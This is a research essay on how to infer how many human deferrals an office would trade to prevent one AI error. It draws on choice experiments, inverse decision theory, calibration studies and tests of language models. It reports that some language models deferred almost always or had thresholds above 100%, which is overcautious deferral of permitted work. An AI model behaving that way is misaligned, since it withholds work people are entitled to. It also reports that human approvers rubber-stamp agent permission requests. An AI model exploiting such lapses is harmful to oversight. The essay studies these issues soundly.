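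An analyst learns more by asking about different confidence levels than by repeating a question, which adds nothing if people answer consistently. For example, an official who accepts an answer at 0.90 confidence but rejects one at 0.80 treats one error as being as bad as somewhere between 5 and 10 deferrals. With responses at enough different levels, the analyst can estimate a threshold.

Developers of AI agents have started to offer people options beyond accept and reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which let a person confirm an action or take back control to change its details. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products in which people can approve, edit or reject an action, or attach comments to an approval. An edit shows what was wrong with a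 proposal and how far off it was. If a caseworker changes a payment from 640 euros to 460, the office learns that the system was off by 180 euros, but not how many reviews the caseworker would accept to prevent such a mistake.

### Preference, indifference and indecision

These calculations assume that the official has a rate. But an official who picks policy A over policy B, the two options in the small-improvement test, may not prefer it. She may find them equally good, in which case her rate is exactly 7.5, or be unable to rank them, in which case she may have no rate at all. Indifference is more informative than a preference, which gives only a bound, but we can't tell from a forced choice whether she preferred A, was indifferent or couldn't rank the two.

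To distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options, the office has to let people do something other than choose. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, bases an experiment on a point that the economist Eric Danan formalized. Someone who is indifferent doesn't care which option they get, so they lose nothing by letting another person or a random draw choose. Someone who can't rank the options may prefer to put off choosing, even at a small cost.

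Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went into a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. An indifferent customer would have bought one at random.

### Experiments that let people decline to choose

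Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose. Their subjects, at the University of St Andrews, saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, a computer drew one menu for each subject to make a final choice from. One subject in four won the headset they had chosen.

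Subjects lost money if they changed their minds, and less if they deferred. In the second of the two experiments, winners started with £8 and lost £6 if they switched to a different headset, or 50p if they had deferred. Some subjects in the first experiment may have deferred to get more information, since they could try out the headsets before the final choice, but the second experiment removed that reason.

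People who were free to defer generally made more consistent choices than those who were not. A model in which people choose when they have a clear favourite and otherwise defer also explained their behaviour better than one in which they can rank everything. Those who deferred scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among those who could not defer, indecisive people were more likely than decisive ones to contradict themselves. This suggests that forcing an answer turns some indecision into inconsistency, which an analyst could mistake for carelessness.

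Allowing deferral doesn't separate indecision from indifference, because someone who finds two headsets equally good just picks one. Gerasimou therefore let people select several options at once. The 273 subjects in the analysis faced 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards. Selecting everything on a menu meant accepting a random pair, at no cost. Subjects in one of the two groups could also defer. One menu was drawn at the end, and subjects who had deferred on it chose from it then and received £2.10 in cash instead of £2.40. Switching to a pair they had not selected earlier reduced the cash to £1.20.

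Subjects who could defer did so on 7.4% of menus, and on 12% of menus with only two options. 51% of them deferred at least once. Among those who could defer, 13% made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly, compared with 4% of those who couldn't. Part of this gap could arise because deferring leaves fewer choices that can contradict each other. Gerasimou checked this by simulating random choices from the menus on which each subject hadn't deferred. Almost none of these simulated subjects were perfectly consistent, so luck doesn't explain the 13%. Subjects who couldn't defer also selected everything on a menu more often (8.5%, against 6.9%). Some of them may have been undecided but reported indifference because they couldn't defer.

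Gerasimou then compared each person's choices with three models. In one, the person ranks all the options and picks the best. The other two allow for pairs that the person can't rank. In the published version, Gerasimou (2026) finds that one or another of the models explains the choices of around 55% of subjects well. The complete-ranking model fits best for 33% of all subjects, and a model with incomplete preferences fits best for 22%. Two in five of the people whose choices fit a model well therefore seem to have gaps in their preferences. The remaining 45% of subjects fit none of the models closely, so an analyst would have little basis for assuming that each of them had a stable rate.

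In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they were indifferent between two gambles, or that they didn't know which they preferred. More than 1,300 online subjects compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers and paid them according to what those preferences predicted in a question they never faced. When subjects said they didn't know, the researchers left that comparison out of the estimate, which gave subjects a reason not to guess.

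In the main sample, 39% of subjects said at least once that they didn't know. Subjects gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in about 7% of theirs. Doubt about the odds wasn't the main cause. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one comparison that they couldn't make, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Stating the probability outright left the overall share unchanged. By analogy, measuring the system's accuracy more precisely would not help an official who is unsure how bad an error is.

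The 3% figure suggests that forced answers to simple questions are mostly meaningful, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that they probably approximate people's tastes fairly well. The figure is less reassuring for the benefits office, because the share of people who reported indecision at least once rose from 39% to 76% when the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous. Indecision can also be rare across all possible questions but common on the ones the office most needs answered. An official who finds any rate from 4 to 20 defensible can easily say that the system should act at confidence 0.97 and defer at 0.60, but has no answer at 0.90 or 0.80, where answers would fix the threshold.

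### How people answer approval prompts

Coding agents often ask for approval, and users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also finds that users often interrupt an agent as it moves from planning to execution.

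An approval rate of 97% could mean that people approve out of habit, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

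The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support a decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. The decline during sessions is still consistent with habit, though boredom with a paid task may have contributed.

If the office's caseworkers were as inattentive as these testers, they would reject only about 3 of the 20 wrong decisions among the 200 claims at 0.90. An office that counted every approval as a correct decision would estimate the system's accuracy on these claims at about 98.5% instead of 90%. At an exchange rate of 20, the threshold is 0.95, so the office would let the system act on these claims when it should defer them.

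People who use agents describe similar habits. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the survey respondents about permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Approving a deletion is therefore better evidence than approving a file search, although the two look the same in the records.

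Answers also vary with how the system asks. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these. In a second group, a model handled some of the routine actions, and people allowed 46%. People who had set their own rules allowed 67% of the ones they were asked about. The request to read private messages was approved by 35% of the first group and 74% of those with rules. The groups aren't fully comparable, because people with rules saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and Yan assigned some of them to the group without randomisation. Not every such approval is a lapse either, since people may welcome help they didn't request. But an analyst who assumed a fixed rate behind these answers could get a different rate from each design.

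Many actions get no answer. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involve agents with blanket approval. The remaining answers come from people who still put up with the prompts, and their exchange rates between error and deferral costs may differ from everyone else's.

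People might answer more carefully if they received fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. But before those more careful answers arrive, someone has to decide how uncertain an action must be for a person to see it.

### A button for "cannot say"

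An easy improvement is to add a third button labelled "cannot say". Costa-Gomes and colleagues similarly recommend an "I don't know" option in surveys, which would give a more accurate picture of what people prefer. The benefits office could use the button when it asks officials to compare policies or asks caseworkers whether a deferral was worthwhile, and leave those answers out when it estimates R. A separate button for "equally good" would also help, because an indifferent official reveals an exact rate. If someone presses "cannot say" on a live claim, the claim would have to go to a colleague, because the claimant still needs a decision.

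The main objection is that people may not say they are undecided even when they can. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects made the same comparisons in two rounds, one that forced them to choose and one that also let them say they didn't know. For 95% of them, at least one strict preference stated in the unforced round was the opposite of their forced choice. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret such reversals as indecision that people either didn't report or weren't aware of. Some reversals could be slips, but they were most common on the comparisons that other subjects most often said they couldn't make.

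People may also press the button too readily. Sixteen of the 35 people who set rules in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, and Gerasimou had to exclude five subjects who deferred on every menu despite the cost. An office that offered the button for free might get many "cannot say" answers from people who just didn't want to think about the question.

Another method is to ask people where their doubt begins and ends. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe experiments by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer in which people compared a gamble with a rising list of sums of money. For each sum, they said whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. They then gave their best estimate of the point at which they would switch. An office could do the same with a list of deferrals per error prevented, and an official might be unsure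 from 4 to 20. One weakness, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, is that the reward depends only on the best estimate, so people lose nothing by reporting a range that is too wide or too narrow.

The office can catch some unreported indecision by asking a few questions twice, several weeks apart. In March, an official might accept 7 deferrals to prevent one error, then refuse the same trade in April, without pressing "cannot say" either time. Neither answer is then a reliable guide to the rate, unless the official has changed their mind or is almost exactly indifferent.

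## Inferring the threshold from past accept and reject decisions

A single yes or no only bounds a person's exchange rate between errors and deferrals. Many answers on cases with different confidence levels can show the person's threshold, which is the confidence level where they switch from rejecting to accepting. This method is called inverse decision theory because it infers costs from decisions, whereas ordinary decision theory uses costs to find the best decisions. Kalatu Davies and a group led by Richard Swartz introduced it in 2005 and 2006 to study how doctors decide on treatment.

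*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how many decisions the method needs and when it fails. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The analyst knows whether the doctor treated each patient and how likely a heart attack was, given what the doctor saw. If the doctor treats everyone with a probability above 10% and nobody below it, the threshold is 10%.

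### From four costs to one number

The doctor's decision has four possible outcomes, each with its own cost. Write C₁₀ for the cost of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack and C₀₁ for the cost of failing to treat someone who is. C₁₁ and C₀₀ are the costs of treating and not treating correctly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number matters:

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀)/(C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

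The threshold c is the extra cost of treating a patient needlessly, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of missing a heart attack. The costs reduce to this one ratio because the doctor can't change who is having a heart attack, so only the difference between treating and not treating matters for each patient. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.1.

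Laidlaw and Russell don't discuss deferral, but their formula applies to it directly. Replace "treat" with "let the system act" and "is having a heart attack" with "the system's decision is right". A correct action then costs nothing and an error costs c_E. A deferral costs c_D whether or not the system would have been right. The formula becomes

c = (c_E − c_D)/(c_E + c_D − c_D − 0) = 1 − c_D/c_E

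This is the threshold τ from the cost-ratio rule. If an official lets the system act on claims at or above 0.875 and defers the rest, the implied exchange rate R is 8. This inference requires the official to be deciding whether the system should act, because approving a decision after checking it gives no information about R.

The calculation also assumes that the official expects caseworkers to make no mistakes. An official who expects some mistakes will set a lower threshold. For example, an official who switches at 0.89 may have a rate of 20 and expect caseworkers to get 6% of claims wrong, or have a rate of about 9 and expect them to get none wrong. Both lead to the same decisions, so the analyst needs to find out separately how often the official expects caseworkers to be wrong.

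### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an analyst wants to be within ε of the true threshold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this takes at most

log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

decisions, using the natural logarithm. Here p_c measures how common cases are near the threshold: a share of at least p_c·ε must lie within ε above it, and the same share within ε below it.

The proof needs only one accepted case just above the threshold and one rejected case just below it, because the threshold must lie between them. The chance that m decisions include no case in the upper interval is at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m·p_c·ε). With the stated number of decisions, this chance is at most δ/2. The same holds for the lower interval, so the total chance of failure is at most δ.

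If confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the analyst needs 74 decisions, or 738 if ε is reduced to 0.005. Laidlaw and Russell show that no other way of analysing the same observations can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

Decisions about clear-cut cases don't help locate the threshold. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, however they weigh freedom against public health. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more informative, because people with different priorities would decide differently. If every case is certain, p_c is zero near the threshold, and no number of decisions can locate the threshold.

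The benefits office has a milder version of this problem. Its claims have only five confidence levels, so however many decisions an official makes on them, they can only place the official's rate within a range, such as 5 to 10. The 400 claims at 0.99 are the largest group but the least useful, because accepting them shows only that the rate is at most 100.

A small error in the threshold can also cause a large error in the exchange rate. A threshold of 0.95 implies a rate of 20, but if the analyst knows the threshold only to within 0.03, the rate could be anywhere from 12.5 to 50. The same margin around a threshold of 0.75 gives a range of only 3.6 to 4.5. In general, the error in the rate R is about R² times the error in the threshold τ, so the method is least precise for people who think errors are very serious. Estimating a rate of 20 to within about 10% requires a threshold accurate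 to about 0.005, which is why it takes the 738 decisions.

An office that only wants to copy an official's threshold can ignore this, as long as it keeps the same system and reviewers. If costs change, it needs the exchange rate, R. For example, if reviews cost twice as much, R would halve, and a threshold of 0.95 ± 0.03 would become 0.90 ± 0.06.

### People who decide imperfectly

People often overlook information. Laidlaw and Russell allow for this by assuming that a person makes the best use of whatever information they consider. For example, a hurried doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An analyst who knows this can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements alone, and the original bound on the number of decisions still applies.

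Skipping this step can badly distort the result. Suppose again that the 200 claims at 0.90 are a mix of claims at 0.99 and 0.81, and that an official with a rate of 8 sees only the average. The official accepts all 200 and rejects the claims at 0.80. An analyst who used the finer probabilities would see acceptance at 0.81 and rejection at 0.80 and conclude that the rate was between 5 and 5.3, a narrow range that excludes the true rate of 8.

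If the analyst doesn't know which information the person uses, the number of decisions needed to reach error ε grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. The result also requires a technical condition, and in some cases where that condition fails, the threshold can't be identified at all.

Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data can't identify the threshold if we assume only that a person comes close to the lowest possible cost. At a rate of 9, the office's total cost is 470 if the system acts on the claims at 0.90 and 490 if it defers them. An official who settles for anything within 5% of the minimum could choose either, so we can infer little about the rate from the choice. Laidlaw and Russell also acknowledge that analysts rarely know the true probabilities, and that people may not minimise expected cost.

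### Choosing which cases to ask about

An analyst who waits for cases to arrive learns the threshold slowly because most cases are far from it. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) let the computer choose the cases instead. They describe the process as a game in which the expert and the computer both score higher when the computer's final estimate is closer to the expert's threshold.

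The computer uses probabilistic bisection, a method that Michael Horstein published in 1963. It starts by treating every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then shows the expert a case at the median of its current beliefs, so that the threshold is equally likely to be above or below that point. After each answer it updates its beliefs and moves to the new median. With an official who never makes a mistake and has a rate of 12, and so a threshold of about 0.917, it works like this:

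| Question | Confidence of the case | Answer | Range left for the threshold | Range left for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Defer | 0.5 to 1 | 2 or more |
| 2 | 0.75 | Defer | 0.75 to 1 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 0.875 | Defer | 0.875 to 1 | 8 or more |
| 4 | 0.9375 | Act | 0.875 to 0.9375 | 8 to 16 |

The midpoint of the last range is within 0.03 of any threshold in that range. Four questions therefore give a precision of 0.05, which took 74 decisions with passive observation, and seven give the precision that took 738. Robertson and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better when the answers contain no errors.

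The table also shows that four questions can leave R uncertain by a factor of two. An office that wants the rate itself could bisect on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a range of 2 to 128, four questions would narrow the rate to a range whose top is about 1.3 times its bottom.

If answers are sometimes wrong, the computer adjusts the probability of each possible threshold without ruling any out. Suppose each answer is right three times in four. After a "defer" at 0.5, the computer multiplies the probability of every threshold above 0.5 by 1.5 and of every threshold below it by 0.5. (The paper's printed algorithm has these two multipliers the wrong way round.) The next question is at 0.667, instead of the 0.75 it would be if answers were always right, and another "defer" moves the question to 0.778. The estimate still converges quickly, as long as the error rate is the same at every value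 tested.

But people are least reliable near their own threshold, where most bisection questions fall. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the parallel example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where tests near the right dose are the hardest to interpret. Robertson and colleagues deal with this by asking about several similar cases until one answer leads by enough votes. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%, their formula requires ten answers even if all of them agree. If people split 60 to 40, it requires about 420, so a bisection with four questions can take hundreds of answers.

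Robertson and colleagues tested the method on a data set of 569 breast tumours. After 15 decisions, the average error in the threshold was between 0.048 and 0.063 when the computer chose the cases, and between 0.171 and 0.194 with passive observation. Doubling the number of decisions barely changed either range. Even when the computer chose the cases, an error of 0.05 around a threshold of 0.90 means R could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20.

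The researchers used data from real tumours but simulated the decision makers with programs, each using 15, 25 or all 30 of the recorded features. Their "true" threshold was also an estimate, made by applying passive inverse decision theory to the full training data. They name the lack of human subjects as the main limitation.

### Thresholds inferred from real decisions

Medical researchers have applied similar methods to people. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) asked glaucoma specialists about 50 invented patients with high eye pressure. A published formula gave each patient's risk of developing glaucoma within five years, but the doctors didn't see this estimate. They rated how likely they would be to recommend treatment, from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

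The 56 doctors in the analysis had an average threshold of 23%, but their thresholds varied widely. The most common values were between 10% and 20%, close to the 10% to 15% that earlier experts and analyses had recommended. Three doctors never recommended treatment, so they had no switching point. Boland and Lehmann set these doctors' thresholds halfway between the highest risk among the patients and 100%, and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary.

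Thresholds inferred from decisions can differ from the ones people reach by weighing costs directly. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate health students when to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. When the students listed the harms of both mistakes and divided 100 points among them, the average threshold was about 50%, which implies that a missed case is as bad as a needless treatment. Their yes-or-no decisions on described patients gave a threshold of about 36%, which implies that a missed case is 1.8 times as bad as a needless treatment. Jacobs and colleagues note that the two kinds of method may not estimate the same thing, since actual decisions can follow guidelines rather than a weighing of harms.

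A larger study casts more doubt on treating thresholds as measures of how people weigh possible errors. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) gave 5,468 people one short scenario each. The scenario stated how strong the evidence was, from 20% to 100%, and people answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man had committed a crime. The researchers defined the threshold as the strength of evidence at which half of the answers were yes. When people had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, the threshold was 83% in legal scenarios and 66% in others, such as medical or financial ones.

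In another experiment, Hartsough and colleagues also told participants the consequences of a yes, such as $10,000 or $100,000 in costs, or one year or ten years in prison. The thresholds hardly moved. If participants were minimising expected cost and only a wrong yes became ten times as bad, a threshold of 60% should have risen to about 94%. Participants hadn't overlooked the difference, since people in a separate test rated the higher costs as clearly more severe. Participants may have felt that a heavier sentence also made a wrong acquittal worse, which would leave the ratio unchanged. The scenarios were also hypothetical, but the wording of the instructions and the setting still moved the thresholds much more than the stated costs did.

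Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked 18 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. They then calculated the cost ratio that best explained each model's decisions. The ratios varied widely between models and with how much the same model reasoned.

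The researchers also checked the method in a way that is hard to do with people, by telling the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. For most of the more capable OpenAI and DeepSeek configurations, the ratio inferred from the decisions closely matched the one in the instruction. Anthropic's models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models hardly moved when they answered without reasoning first. So the method can recover a ratio when a decision maker is using one, but this doesn't show that a model or an official was using one before being given it.

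*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that could diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer. In some tasks the models almost always deferred, so the inferred cost of a deferral was close to zero and the exchange rate was very large. When the question included the model's own earlier probability estimate, the model deferred less and the inferred cost of a deferral rose, although only the presentation of the uncertainty had changed. The cost ratios the models stated predicted only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the inferred ratios matched 61% to 82%.

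### A random threshold read as a price

Acceptance usually rises gradually with confidence rather than jumping from 0% to 100% at a single level. Robertson and colleagues prove that any such curve can be read as a threshold that the person draws at random for each case. If people accept 30% of claims at 0.80 confidence and 70% at 0.90, then 30% of the thresholds are at or below 0.80 and another 40% are between 0.80 and 0.90. The proof assumes that acceptance starts at 0% and reaches 100%, but some participants in the study by Hartsough and colleagues said no even when the evidence was at 100%. No exchange rate explains this, because there was no chance of error.

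This result lets one algorithm handle careless experts, poorly informed experts and groups who disagree. When costs are incommensurable, it is also the method's main weakness. Suppose that the office's records show no acceptances at 0.60, 50% at both 0.80 and 0.90, and 100% from 0.97 upwards. At least three different situations could produce this pattern:

- The head of finance has a rate of 4 and accepts at 0.80 and 0.90. The claimants' adviser has a rate of 20 and rejects at both. Each answers half of the questions.
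- One official finds every rate from 4 to 20 defensible, and tosses a coin whenever those rates disagree.
- One official has a definite rate of 7 but guesses when a claim is close to the threshold.

A curve fitted to these answers would cross 50% at about 0.85, which implies a rate of 6.7. That rate is nearly right for the official who guesses, but nobody holds it in the other two situations. The calculation can't reveal the problem because it uses only the acceptance shares, which are the same in all three situations.

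When people disagree, the median is a reasonable voting rule because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, nobody gains by misreporting their threshold if the group adopts it. With only two voters, though, any threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 is a median, which leaves R anywhere from 4 to 20. This justification also doesn't apply to a single undecided official, since there is no more reason to think the middle of the range is correct than any other part of it.

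The office can detect disagreement by recording who gave each answer and asking everyone about the same claims. Hartsough and colleagues collected one answer per person, so their curves can't show how much of the gradual rise comes from differences between people. Separating indecision from noise in one person's answers is harder. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) shows that a gradual curve can arise simply because telling similar cases apart takes effort, so its shape depends on what people value and how well they understand the case. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) develops ways to identify when random choices can be attributed to indifference, indecision or trying things out.

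Response times may also help. According to *Time will tell* (2018), analysts can't infer preferences from noisy choices without making assumptions about the noise, but response times can replace those assumptions. An office could easily record them. The method is still meant to recover an underlying preference, though, and an undecided official may not have one.

A simpler approach is to allow answers other than yes or no. Gerasimou let people select several options or put off choosing, and Boland and Lehmann let doctors answer "unsure" because a forced choice would have hidden their uncertainty. But Boland and Lehmann then defined the threshold as the risk at which yes and no were equally likely, which reduced each doctor's range of doubt to a single number. The benefits office could keep the range. If an official says no at 0.60, "unsure" at 0.80 and 0.90, and yes at 0.97, the lowest rate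 they find acceptable is between 2.5 and 5, and the highest is between 10 and 33.

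## Thresholds that vary with the situation

An official may answer differently about two kinds of claim even when the system's confidence is the same. For example, the official might let the system decide heating grants at a confidence of 0.90 but send rent support claims at 0.90 to a caseworker. No single threshold fits both answers, but the benefits office may not need two, because the answers have at least three possible explanations.

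### Three explanations for the same answers

The official may think errors on rent claims are worse. The office can correct a wrong heating grant a month later, while a family that wrongly loses its rent support may lose its home. If the exchange rate, R, is 8 for heating grants and 20 for rent claims, the thresholds are 0.875 and 0.95, and both answers at 0.90 are correct. R can also depend on who is harmed and how busy the reviewers are. In their study of emergency triage, Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably want different trade-offs.

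Alternatively, the official may have a rate of 8 for both kinds of claim but know that the system is overconfident about rent. If only 80% of its rent decisions at a stated confidence of 0.90 are right, a caseworker should make those decisions instead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If stated confidence is 0.10 too high, a system with a threshold of 0.875 acts on any decision with at least a 0.775 chance of being right. A threshold of 0.775 would be correct only at a rate of about 4.4.

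The difference may also come from the circumstances of the decision rather than the claims. Perhaps the rent claims came up in the morning and the heating grants late in the afternoon, when the official was tired and approved more readily. The wording of the question or a serious mistake in the previous case could also change how readily the official approves.

| Explanation | Rate for heating grants | Rate for rent claims | Evidence for it | Remedy |
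|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on rent claims are worse | 8 | 20 | The difference survives both checks below | Two thresholds |
| The system is overconfident about rent | 8 | 8 | Careful checks find more errors than the confidence implies | Recalibration |
| The official's answers drift during the day | Varies | Varies | The difference disappears when claims come in random order | Better measurement |

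The accept and reject records are identical in all three situations, so the office can't use them to choose a remedy, and the wrong one can do harm later. Suppose the office mistakes overconfidence for higher stakes and raises the threshold for rent claims to 0.95. For now, this correctly defers claims with a stated confidence of 0.90. If the supplier then corrects the overconfidence, the office will still defer rent claims at 0.90, although at a rate of 8 the system should decide them.

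*Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) describes an experiment in which the threshold, the amount of evidence a person gathered before answering, differed between easy and hard trials when averaged over 20 participants. A single threshold that fell as time passed could explain this difference without people setting a separate threshold for each difficulty, because they took longer over hard trials and so answered them when the threshold was lower.

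Comparing error rates doesn't always separate the explanations either. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows this with police searches of two hypothetical groups of drivers. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those they search. For blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. These numbers fit a search threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean officers treat red drivers more harshly. They fit equally well if the threshold for blue drivers is 25%, which would mean officers treat blue drivers more harshly. In the second case, blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so those searched tend to be further above the threshold.

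In this example, the benefits office is better placed than the police because it records the system's confidence for each claim. But it has the same problem if officials rely on information missing from the record, such as a claimant's letter.

### Correcting confidence group by group

A model can look well calibrated overall while its confidence is badly wrong within groups of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used models' decisions to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an average estimate of 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one set of loan applications and 27 points too high on one set of online comments.

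A confidence threshold that suits one kind of question may not suit another, because a model's calibration can differ between them. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options such as categories for a support ticket, on 1,065 questions. On questions with 11 or more options, its average confidence was 94.7% but its accuracy was 72.2%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63.3% and its accuracy 68.7%. Applying a single correction to all questions raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because the first group needed lower confidence and the second needed higher.

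The researchers then chose cut-offs that aimed for 10% errors among the questions that the model answered:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off per group, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |
| One cut-off, after recalibrating each group | 46.3% | 10.5% |

The single cut-off on the original scale had to be high enough to exclude confident mistakes on questions with many options, and this also excluded nearly everything else. Recalibration leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so one cut-off on the recalibrated scale corresponds to a different cut-off for each group on the original scale. This is why the other two methods performed almost equally well.

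When the exchange rate changes after recalibration, the office only has to move the one threshold that all the groups share. If it uses separate cut-offs on the original scale instead, it has to work out each one again from the checked cases.

The same reasoning explains why separate thresholds for each class of land image beat Chow's single threshold in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000). Errors in the estimated probabilities can differ between classes, and a threshold for each class can offset them. This is a reason to vary the threshold even when every mistake is equally bad.

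Yamin and colleagues make a similar recommendation for different models. Most of the models they tested ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the same cost ratio could require a different cut-off for each model. They suggest that a hospital choose a target ratio and find the cut-off that achieves it on a sample of its own reviewed cases.

Some methods set a threshold for each class without a specified cost. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, let a system reject a group of cases only if its accuracy on them is not significantly better than a coin toss. Among the thresholds that pass this test, they choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on the remaining cases.

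The method still implies an exchange rate between errors and deferrals. Suppose the benefits office's 1,000 claims form one class. The system is right on 60 of the 100 claims it is least confident about, and a fair coin gives more than 60 heads in 100 tosses less than 2% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the method would therefore not defer these claims or any others, and the system would make all 90 errors. Deferring nothing is the best policy only if avoiding one error is worth at most 2.5 deferrals.

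Recalibration also has limits. Within Khan and Misri's group of questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 points on Arabic, so no single correction for the group could suit both. Their questions were synthetic, with labels from a language model. When they tested the correction on a data set they had not used to fit it, the average calibration error across groups fell from 0.143 to only 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the data sets.

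If the system ranks cases wrongly, neither a higher threshold nor a correction that preserves the ranking will help. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a threshold can lower accuracy if some band of cases is more accurate than the cases ranked above it. For example, if the rent rules change and the system confidently applies the old ones, its most confident decisions may be its worst. Raising the threshold would then keep those decisions and defer better ones.

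Doku found a milder version of this with film ratings. When the test ratings came from a later period, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as random abstention did. Measures that used recent data or disagreement between several models broke it less often. In such cases the office needs a better confidence signal before it considers a different threshold.

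### Whether language models adjust to the stakes

An office might hope that a language model would adjust its threshold to each situation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or keep a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. The model then made its prediction and chose whether to act on it or defer to a person. They fitted a straight line to each model's deferrals and defined its threshold as the accuracy at which it would defer half the time.

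The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. No exchange rate fits a threshold above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. An office that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would raise its implied exchange rate from about 2 to about 11, even if nobody had decided to change it.

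The researchers also told two models that an error was four times as bad as a deferral, which makes 75% the best threshold. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate of correct choices rose from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason at length, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% with the ratio alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

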